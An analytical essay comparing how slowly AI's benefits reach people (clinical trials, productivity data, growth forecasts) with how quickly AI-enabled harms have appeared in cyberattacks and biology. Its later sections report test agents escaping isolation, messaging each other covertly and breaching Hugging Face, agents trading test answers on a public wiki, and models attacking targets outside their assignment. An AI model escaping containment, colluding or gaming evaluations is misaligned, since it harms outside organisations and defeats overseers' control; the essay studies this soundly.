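If the same model can both help and harm, people will first feel whichever use takes effect sooner. Useful results often take a long time to benefit people. A promising molecule isn't a medicine until doctors have tested it on patients, and faster programming doesn't make anyone richer until the programs do something people want. These delays also determine how soon abundance could start to change people's motives.

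### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", after the economic idea of how much one more worker or machine adds to output when everything else stays the same. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five things that can limit the returns to intelligence. Cells and machines can only run so fast. Scientists may lack data, as particle physicists do. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits restrict what people will do or allow, and the laws of physics limit what is possible.

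Amodei's forecast concerns what he calls "powerful AI", a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work alone for weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects powerful AI to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the first 5 to 10 years after it exists. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

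The forecast rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

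Niko McCarty, a science writer, thinks laboratory work is a bigger obstacle than this suggests. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, he points out that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. Biologists often can't tell whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. He quotes a researcher whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. An AI system directing the work through robots would have needed a robot that could notice an oily film on a dish.

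Amodei proposes running many projects at once to make up for slow experiments. That would increase the number of discoveries per decade but might not make the first one come sooner. A cure that requires ten consecutive six-month experiments takes five years. A thousand laboratories could find a thousand such cures in that time and still have none after four years.

### Why clinical trials are slow

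New drugs usually go through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on enough patients to satisfy a regulator. Amodei thinks these trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and measuring such a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months might have been enough. He expects very good drugs to need about a year from start to finish.

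The statistics partly support him. Suppose half the people in a trial take a drug for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, and the other half take a placebo. If the drug prevents 30 per cent of fractures, researchers need to see about 330 fractures across the two groups to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. If it prevents 80 per cent, they need only about 16, so the trial can be much smaller or shorter.

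In a later interview, Amodei again suggested that clinical trials could take a year. Ruxandra Teslo, who works on reforming trials, wrote a response. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* separates the chance that a trial succeeds from the time it takes. About 90 per cent of the drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well lower that rate. But companies would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait to see the drug's effects.

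Osteoporosis is her main example. Researchers can test treatments on a type of rat whose response predicts the human response unusually well, and 83.7 per cent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Even a drug that is likely to work is expensive to test, because fractures are rare. A trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

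An extraordinarily good osteoporosis drug would need fewer patients in its trial, so this example doesn't refute Amodei. Safety is a harder limit, because detecting rare side effects takes many patients however well the drug works. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 60 people has only a 6 per cent chance of including a case, while one that gives it to 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. An AI system that could reliably predict side effects would help, but Teslo argues that it would have to learn from human data, which come from trials.

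Slow trials also influence which diseases companies try to treat. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research spending than solid tumours. Regulators usually accept early signs of benefit in blood cancer trials, so those trials are shorter. For solid tumours, they accept such signs about half the time. If AI makes drugs easier to design but trials stay slow, patients whose diseases respond visibly to treatment within months should benefit first. Treatments for ageing, which Amodei hopes could double the human lifespan, would come much later.

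Governments could shorten some of these delays by accepting more "surrogate endpoints", measurements that predict a benefit before patients feel it, such as bone density instead of fractures. Establishing bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process rather than a lack of scientific ability. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo informally that Australian sites start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones. Amodei also hopes that AI will help improve the trial system. He and Teslo disagree more about whether better drugs would speed up trials without reform than about whether trials could be faster.

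### One drug's progress

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gradually makes it harder to breathe. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) explains that the company used one AI system to choose a protein to target and another to design a molecule to block it. The leader of the Phase III trial says nobody had previously linked the protein to fibrosis.

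| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants orphan status, which encourages work on rare diseases |
| 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the Phase IIa results |
| July 2026 | Insilico announces the start of Phase III |
| September 2026 | The first Phase III patient takes the drug |
| Mid-2029 to mid-2030 | Approval, if all goes well |

The main result so far comes from a trial of 71 Chinese patients, in which doctors measured how much air they could forcefully breathe out after a full breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that after 12 weeks, that volume had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking the highlighted dose and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each group was small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over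 years. The researchers called for longer and larger trials.

The Phase III trial of rentosertib will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals for 52 weeks. The trial's leader expects approval three to four years after Phase III starts, "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Treatment alone will take the full year that Amodei allows for an entire set of trials. Even if AI had designed rentosertib almost instantly, patients outside the trials would still be waiting for it.

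Takeda's zasocitinib, a drug for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to reaching patients than rentosertib. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib as designed with AI. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for approval and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027. AI deserves less credit for this drug than for rentosertib, because a rival company already sold a drug that acts on the same protein.

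Zasocitinib supports Teslo's view that a highly effective drug can still need large trials. In two Phase III trials, 33.4 and 25.2 per cent of patients who took it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1 per cent on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). A few dozen patients in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. Takeda nonetheless submitted results from nearly 3,000 people, including a study of long-term safety, and its trials compared the drug with an existing treatment as well as a placebo.

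### Results in mathematics and biology

Mathematical results can be checked without waiting for trials in patients. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released 722 manuscripts by a model that the company hadn't made public. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can repeat that check without trusting OpenAI, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

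Epoch AI's FrontierMath test also provides outside evidence of the models' mathematical skill. In July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5 per cent on the test's set of extremely hard problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The problems have known answers, so the test measures ability but does not produce new mathematics.

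The claim in biology is harder to assess. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, the enzymes have some support from scientists outside Anthropic, but Claude's contribution is uncertain.

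These results suggest that AI can greatly speed up discovery where findings can be checked quickly. They are much weaker evidence of how soon people's lives will improve, because a correct proof may have no practical use for decades, and an enzyme needs further laboratory work before it can become a treatment or an industrial process.

### The tasks that stay slow

If AI makes 80 per cent of a ten-year process instant, the other 20 per cent still takes two years. The whole process is then five times as fast, however clever the AI becomes. The general rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

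speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes the 80 per cent ten times as fast instead of instant, the process takes 2.8 years. Further improvements to the AI can save at most another 0.8 years.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) builds a fuller model for research, in which progress depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. He represents this last factor by a number, *θ*, which is negative when there are bottlenecks and more negative when they are stronger. In earlier work, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated that *θ* is about −1 in the median field.

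The model also lets researchers move money from the tasks AI has made cheap to the ones that remain. If *p* is now the share of research spending on tasks that AI makes almost infinitely productive, then

increase in the rate of progress = (1 − *p*)^(−1/*b*), where *b* = *θ* / (*θ* − 1)

When *θ* is −1, *b* is one half and the total speed-up is the square of the simple speed-up. Removing 80 per cent of the work makes research five times as fast, and spending five times as much on the remaining tasks makes it another five times as fast, or 25 times as fast overall.

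| Share of the work AI makes instant | Time left from ten years | Simple speed-up | Speed-up if money also accelerates the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 6.7 years | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| Half | 5 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 2 years | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 1 year | 10 times | 100 times |

Which column applies depends on the remaining tasks. A laboratory that needs more technicians can hire them with the money it saves, but a trial that must observe patients for 52 weeks will take at least that long whatever its budget. The simple speed-up is therefore a better guide to the final stages of drug development, while the larger figures may suit fields such as software, where money can buy more testing.

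Jones estimates that labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, and machines, materials and buildings for the rest. If AI made all the non-labour inputs infinitely productive but took over none of people's tasks, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI did the same for just half of those inputs, because software can't replace a telescope or a building, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

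Taking over people's tasks matters more. With *θ* at −1, AI would have to do more than half of human research tasks before progress could become ten times as fast, even with unlimited intelligence. If AI did 60 per cent of the tasks, machines would also need to become about 100 times as productive, and if it did 80 per cent, about ten times. Amodei's forecast would have to meet this demanding condition, because he too expects a tenfold increase in major discoveries. He would reply that his AI could do nearly everything biologists do, by directing robots and human assistants. But if people still have to perform most of the experiments, those tasks would limit progress in the way Jones describes.

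*θ* is uncertain, and the estimate of −1 comes from differences between human researchers, which may be a poor guide to machines. Jones has other reasons to believe in strong bottlenecks. In a minute, a computer can do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has grown far more slowly than computing power. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved an important problem without greatly speeding up the development of medicines.

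Slow productivity growth outside the laboratory may be a second bottleneck. Even if research on solar panels goes ten times as fast, people still need houses, meals and care. Sectors where productivity rises slowly tend to take up a growing share of spending, which limits the growth of the whole economy. Jones therefore thinks AI would have to speed up many kinds of research at once to transform living standards quickly.

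### Investment and productivity

If AI were already making the economy much more efficient, productivity, or output per hour of work, should be rising unusually fast. In American businesses outside farming, it rose 2.1 per cent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is healthy but not exceptional growth. The bureau's revised figures are 3.2 per cent for 2024 and 2.3 per cent for 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, so productivity growth has slowed while AI models have improved.

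Other figures look better for AI. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the annualised growth rate for a single quarter, but quarterly rates vary a lot. It also reports that productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. Language models can't explain all of that improvement, because ChatGPT didn't appear until November 2022.

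The US economy as a whole seems to be growing faster. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government raised its estimate of annualised growth in gross domestic product (GDP) from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, partly because companies had invested more in AI and software. The productivity figures came out before this revision and may rise too. But a 0.9-point increase in one quarter's annualised rate adds only about 0.2 points to growth over the year.

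Investment in AI can raise GDP before AI has made anyone more productive. If a company buys $10 million of American-made servers, GDP counts $10 million of output even if the servers sit idle. If it imports them, investment rises by $10 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount for imports, so GDP doesn't change. The economist James Hamilton says in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment was contributing a great deal to growth, but that its net effect was "more modest" because so much of the equipment came from abroad.

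Companies are adopting AI quickly, though from a low base. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Factory owners took decades to reorganise around electricity, so weak early results don't prove that the gains will stay small.

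Software shows where some of the gains may be getting lost. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of software by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Amdahl's law offers one explanation. If writing code makes up 36 per cent of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, then

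1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.30

This would produce a 30 per cent rise in releases. Programmers might also be writing more code that nobody needs. Either way, the downloads are the best sign of whether users gained anything. They give little reason to think people benefited in proportion to the extra code.

### How far off abundance is

Material abundance would mean that goods and services were cheap enough for people to easily meet their ordinary material needs. Average income measures this imperfectly, but it gives a rough idea of how far away abundance is. Amodei puts output per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. The table shows how long sub-Saharan Africa would take to reach two higher levels at different rates of inflation-adjusted growth per person.

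| Yearly growth | To reach $12,500, roughly China's level today | To reach $75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 103 years | 203 years |
| 2.6% | 71 years | 141 years |
| 10% | 19 years | 38 years |
| 20% | 10 years | 20 years |

The bottom row is Amodei's "dream scenario" for developing countries. Half the growth would come from better economic decisions with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology. If powerful AI arrived in 2027 and growth immediately jumped to 20 per cent, average income in sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present level in about 2037 and America's in about 2047. Amodei stresses that this won't happen by default. He is more confident about medicine, and thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. For example, a malaria vaccine that people need only once would be much easier to distribute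 than a drug they need each time they fall ill.

The top two rows use figures from Jones. Economy-wide productivity has grown at about 1.8 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution, and he considers what would happen if AI raised that to 2.6 per cent. After 150 years, people would be about 50 times as rich as they are now, but the change would do little to bring abundance within most living people's lifetimes. Poor countries can grow much faster by adopting existing technology, as several East Asian economies did in the late twentieth century, when they grew by about 10 per cent a year. AI could help more countries do the same, but weak institutions and corruption, which Amodei also worries about, could still hold them back.

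The evidence from 2026 fits the slow forecast better. Productivity is growing at an ordinary rate, and most American firms don't yet use AI. This doesn't refute the fast forecast, whose timeline starts only when powerful AI exists. But for most of the world to enjoy abundance before the 2040s, powerful AI would have to arrive soon and poor countries would have to grow at twice the pace of the East Asian economies. A date in the second half of the century looks more likely, and it could be even later if AI's effect on growth is as modest as in Jones's example.

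AI's benefits could reach people sooner in some rich countries, though high average income doesn't guarantee it. Teslo points out that London has a housing crisis even though builders have known how to make homes for centuries. AI could design better houses, but builders might still not be allowed to build them. People also need a share of the new wealth, and American workers' share of output has fallen to its lowest level since records began in 1947.

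Several kinds of data would show abundance getting closer. American productivity growth above 4 per cent a year for several years, in construction and health care as well as software, would be hard to explain as a statistical blip or an investment boom. One good year wouldn't be enough, because growth can slow again, as it did after 2024. Rent, food, electricity and medical care should also take up a shrinking share of a low-paid worker's wages. The time from a drug's first human trial to its approval should fall, including for diseases that progress slowly. The strongest evidence of worldwide abundance would come from the poorest countries, where incomes would have to grow by at least 10 per cent a year and new treatments arrive within a few years of their approval elsewhere.

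## How quickly dangerous capabilities have turned into harm

Harm might follow a dangerous capability much faster than benefits follow a useful one, at least when the harm needs only a computer, because attackers don't have to wait for steps such as clinical trials. So far the time between capability and harm has differed greatly among attacks on computer networks, biological weapons and AI agents that do damage nobody asked for.

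### Tests of network attacks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take people 20 hours to complete, AISI estimates. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The table shows how often models have taken over this range and two others.

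| Range | Result published | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
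| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, even the rise from three takeovers to six could easily be luck. GPT-5.5 managed two in an earlier round, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Solving Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no model had done it before, and the Zero Energy results are too lopsided to be chance.

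The first two networks were small and undefended. Zero Energy has much stronger security, and its designers planted no route in for a model to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the designers spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

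Real attackers would face obstacles that the test left out. OpenAI's usual safeguards and an important Windows security feature were off. The network had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also describes a mistake in the router's settings that let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Nobody knows how well the models would have done from the starting point AISI intended.

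AISI still calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a skilled human partner could improve them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

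### Attacks before the tests

In September 2025, seven months before any model finished The Last Ones, Anthropic detected a real attack by the state-sponsored group that was spying with Claude Code. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and the group broke into a few of its targets, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025).

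The test result came after the attack because the test was harder to pass. A model had to complete all 32 steps alone, whereas the spies approved the important steps themselves and gained something even if they failed against most of their targets. One would expect this order if unreliability limits unsupervised agents more than supervised misuse. Harm can therefore come before a demonstration if the demonstration has to meet a higher standard than the attack.

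Automated attacks grew larger over the following months. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server that its researchers found in spring 2026. The server's operator had scanned millions of targets and broken into more than 900, using Claude Code and another agent to help run the operation.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network to find its weaknesses. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one and types a goal in ordinary language. Several agents then work out the commands and run them. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice dated 13 November, gives the main dates.

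| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | A developer called Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| August, or earlier | Attackers start using it |
| 8 October | The developer withdraws it, having intended it for authorised testing |
| Early November | Researchers find more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet |

Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, dates the release to August instead. Whichever date is right, attackers started using the tool within about two months of its release, and perhaps within days.

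Withdrawing the program didn't stop its spread. Other people had already copied and adapted it, and a commercial version is on sale. One of the largest known campaigns began on 17 October, nine days after the withdrawal. The FBI thinks the true number of installations is probably much higher than 1,600, though some of them may belong to legitimate testers.

ARTEX can use models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose the Flash models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These are cheap, capable enough, and don't seem to refuse requests presented as penetration testing, though they were well behind the best models of the time. The attacks became possible because somebody packaged existing abilities in a convenient form, so a forecast based only on the most advanced models would have gotten the timing wrong.

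According to the FBI, ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks, and some users have gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The evidence that it makes skilled attackers faster is stronger than the evidence that it helps novices. In The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike says a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. He says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* that AI mainly adds speed and scale to familiar methods, which defenders can still detect if they watch their systems around the clock.

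### Attempts and confirmed breaches

Reports of these campaigns often list attempted and successful break-ins together. In the campaign that began on 17 October, a Chinese-linked spying group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that intruders were active inside nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, a figure that includes cases in which it has only moderate confidence.

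| Campaign | Attempted or exposed | Confirmed | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies using Claude Code, 2025 | About 30 organisations | A few break-ins, by Anthropic's account | – |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations | Intruders active in 9 | About 140 break-ins |
| South Korean finance | Total unknown | Leaks at 7 firms | More than 67,000 people affected |
| ConnectWise, a software company | More than 2,250 customer accounts within reach | Break-in at its cloud backup service | How many accounts the attackers entered |
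| Websites attacked with Cairn | More than 1,200 sites | 4 companies acknowledge an incident | More than 100 break-ins |

The South Korean leaks included names, identity numbers, incomes and loan limits. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the regulator had found no sign of stolen data that would let someone make payments directly, but that the regulator warned criminals could use the information for fraud. The attackers avoided the banks' main systems and went through less protected ones, such as those for loan agents. CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China was probably responsible, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

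The often-repeated claim that one hacker broke into 100 companies for $5,000 comes from the case in the last row of the table. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the hacker's control panel open on the internet and watched the attacks as they happened. The hacker used Cairn, a free program for running groups of AI agents, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Reuters reviewed the hacker's records and identified some of the victims in a report that NDTV carried as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*.

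The $5,000 is Fagerland's estimate of what the AI models cost to run, not a bill, as TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out. It excludes the hacker's own time. More than 90 per cent of the attempts failed, but at about $4 per attempt the failures hardly mattered. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. One victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the intruder had reached only a separate site with product support information. So there is good original evidence that the break-ins were cheap, but little that data theft was.

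Attackers can pay even less by stealing access to AI models. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to do this, then using the stolen access to search for more.

Breaking in is only part of a profitable crime, and the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much it helps criminals, as they do for scientists (Amdahl's law). In October South Korean police announced the arrest of seven people on suspicion of stealing 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group allegedly used AI tools on 60 of the organisations and demanded $272,000 from 38. Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt* reports that only one victim paid, and that it paid $226. The alleged leader had worked as a penetration tester, and the thefts began almost a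 year before he started using AI extensively, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. The group still had to recruit people to telephone the victims.

Indian authorities say that other AI-assisted attackers stole money by altering business records at financial companies so that legitimate payment systems would pay the attackers. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) puts the unauthorised payments in the tens of millions of rupees, but the authorities haven't disclosed the exact losses.

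It is unclear how much these attacks still depend on people. Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at important decisions and, in one case, gave the agents old login keys from a leak. In another campaign, the security company Kaspersky reported that the attackers broke in by hand and waited two weeks before installing an agent, which took control of the network within four days. Google's researchers say they have seen no evidence of hacking without any human involvement. Fagerland thinks agents no longer need supervision, because the hacker he watched chose the targets and the general method, then left the agents to work for hours. The two views are compatible if Google's researchers count choosing the target as involvement.

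### Biology

AI has not made any known mass-casualty attack possible, in biology or any other field. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the best direct evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

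The trial's main measure was how many people completed the core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), so the trial found no benefit from AI on this measure. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but even that could have been chance.

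Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI might have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would probably have missed a real doubling in the completion rate. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

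For those models, we mainly have the developers' own judgements. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as "High" in biology. In its safety framework, this is the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it concluded that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

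A company may place a model in a higher category as a precaution, so a "High" rating doesn't show that novices have succeeded. The companies also write the thresholds and run many of the tests themselves. Anthropic's judgement doesn't contradict the trial, because the two concern different people. A novice with perfect instructions may still ruin the cells, while a trained team that already has a laboratory may need only the one piece of advice its members can't work out, so AI could help the team sooner than the novice.

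Even then, the time from capability to harm is likely to be longer than in hacking. If a project has five steps, each attempt at a step takes two weeks, and each step needs three attempts on average, the project will take about 30 weeks, even if an AI system answers every question instantly. The hacker with Cairn tried more than 1,200 websites in less than a month, and the agents got immediate feedback on whether an attack had worked. A biological team also has to obtain materials without attracting attention, and its mistakes could infect its own members. These obstacles give governments more time to respond, but they don't indicate how many people an attack would kill if a team got past them.

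### The break-in at Hugging Face

People can misuse a model only once they have access to it, but an autonomous agent can do harm before its developer has released it to anyone. Attackers broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for their hacking ability.

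METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a place to exchange messages and files. They exchanged more than 70,000 there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the American government, the AI discovered unknown flaws by itself, escaped from its test environment and completed the intrusion.

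The agents were hacking because people had set them a hacking test, but nobody had asked them to attack a real company or to cooperate in the way that made the attack possible. METR concluded that the agents' behavior seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test would score them, and less at stealing the answers. It didn't conclude that the behavior was meant to damage Hugging Face or gain power.

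The Breakthrough Journal essay blames the unusual conditions of OpenAI's tests, which better testing might have avoided, while Amodei sees a warning of what misaligned agents might do. Both can be right about the cause, since agents with ordinary aims and a badly designed test were enough to produce the break-in at another company. METR's finding that the motive was to understand a score is only partly reassuring. If such a trivial motive can lead to a break-in, agents don't need hostile goals to cause serious harm.

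Other incidents make it harder to blame one unlucky combination of conditions. Reuters documented thousands of agents, probably OpenAI's, that had used a public wiki to trade answers during a timed test. Outside researchers then searched for the odd names and phrases the agents used and found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Researchers using this method can mistake imitators for agents. Leaving messages on a wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company, so these cases mostly show that agents found ways to communicate outside their tests.

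In July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with the first breach in April. The Anadolu Agency reported that malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Those runs took place without OpenAI's usual protections, and the simulated attacks harmed nobody. AISI has also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests.

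To prevent this kind of harm, a developer has to contain a model from the first test, before anyone has had much time to study what it can do.

### The order so far

The table puts the dangers side by side. For hacking and for autonomous agents, "demonstration" means the first complete takeover of The Last Ones.

| Danger | Demonstration | Access | First recorded harm | Scale of harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
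| Hacking with AI agents | April 2026 | Commercial agents in 2025, ARTEX in July 2026 | September 2025 | Hundreds of reported break-ins, large thefts of personal data, some fraudulent payments |
| Biological weapons | No clear benefit to novices in the 2025 trial; possible help for well-resourced groups by June 2026 | Leading models, with safeguards | None known | None known |
| Autonomous agents | April 2026 | Developers, before release | April 2026 in Anthropic's tests, July at Hugging Face | At least four organisations breached |

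Whether benefit or harm came first depends on which benefit is compared. Programmers had been using Claude Code for months before the spies did. Medical benefits take much longer to arrive. Attackers were using ARTEX within about two months of its release, while rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, is unlikely to reach ordinary patients until at least six years after the FDA granted it orphan status. People who expect dangers first are right about the medical comparison, but the harms have been thefts, fraud and disruption, which are far less severe than the catastrophes many of them fear.

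Attacks are also under-reported, so the first harm may have happened before the first recorded one. Most of the companies in the Cairn hacker's records didn't respond to Reuters. Fagerland found that campaign, and The DFIR Report found the one with 900 break-ins, because the attackers had left their own servers open. CrowdStrike traced the attacks on South Korean banks through a similar mistake. More careful attackers may have started earlier and done more damage. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in most of October, but some of that increase may have come from investigators learning what to look for.

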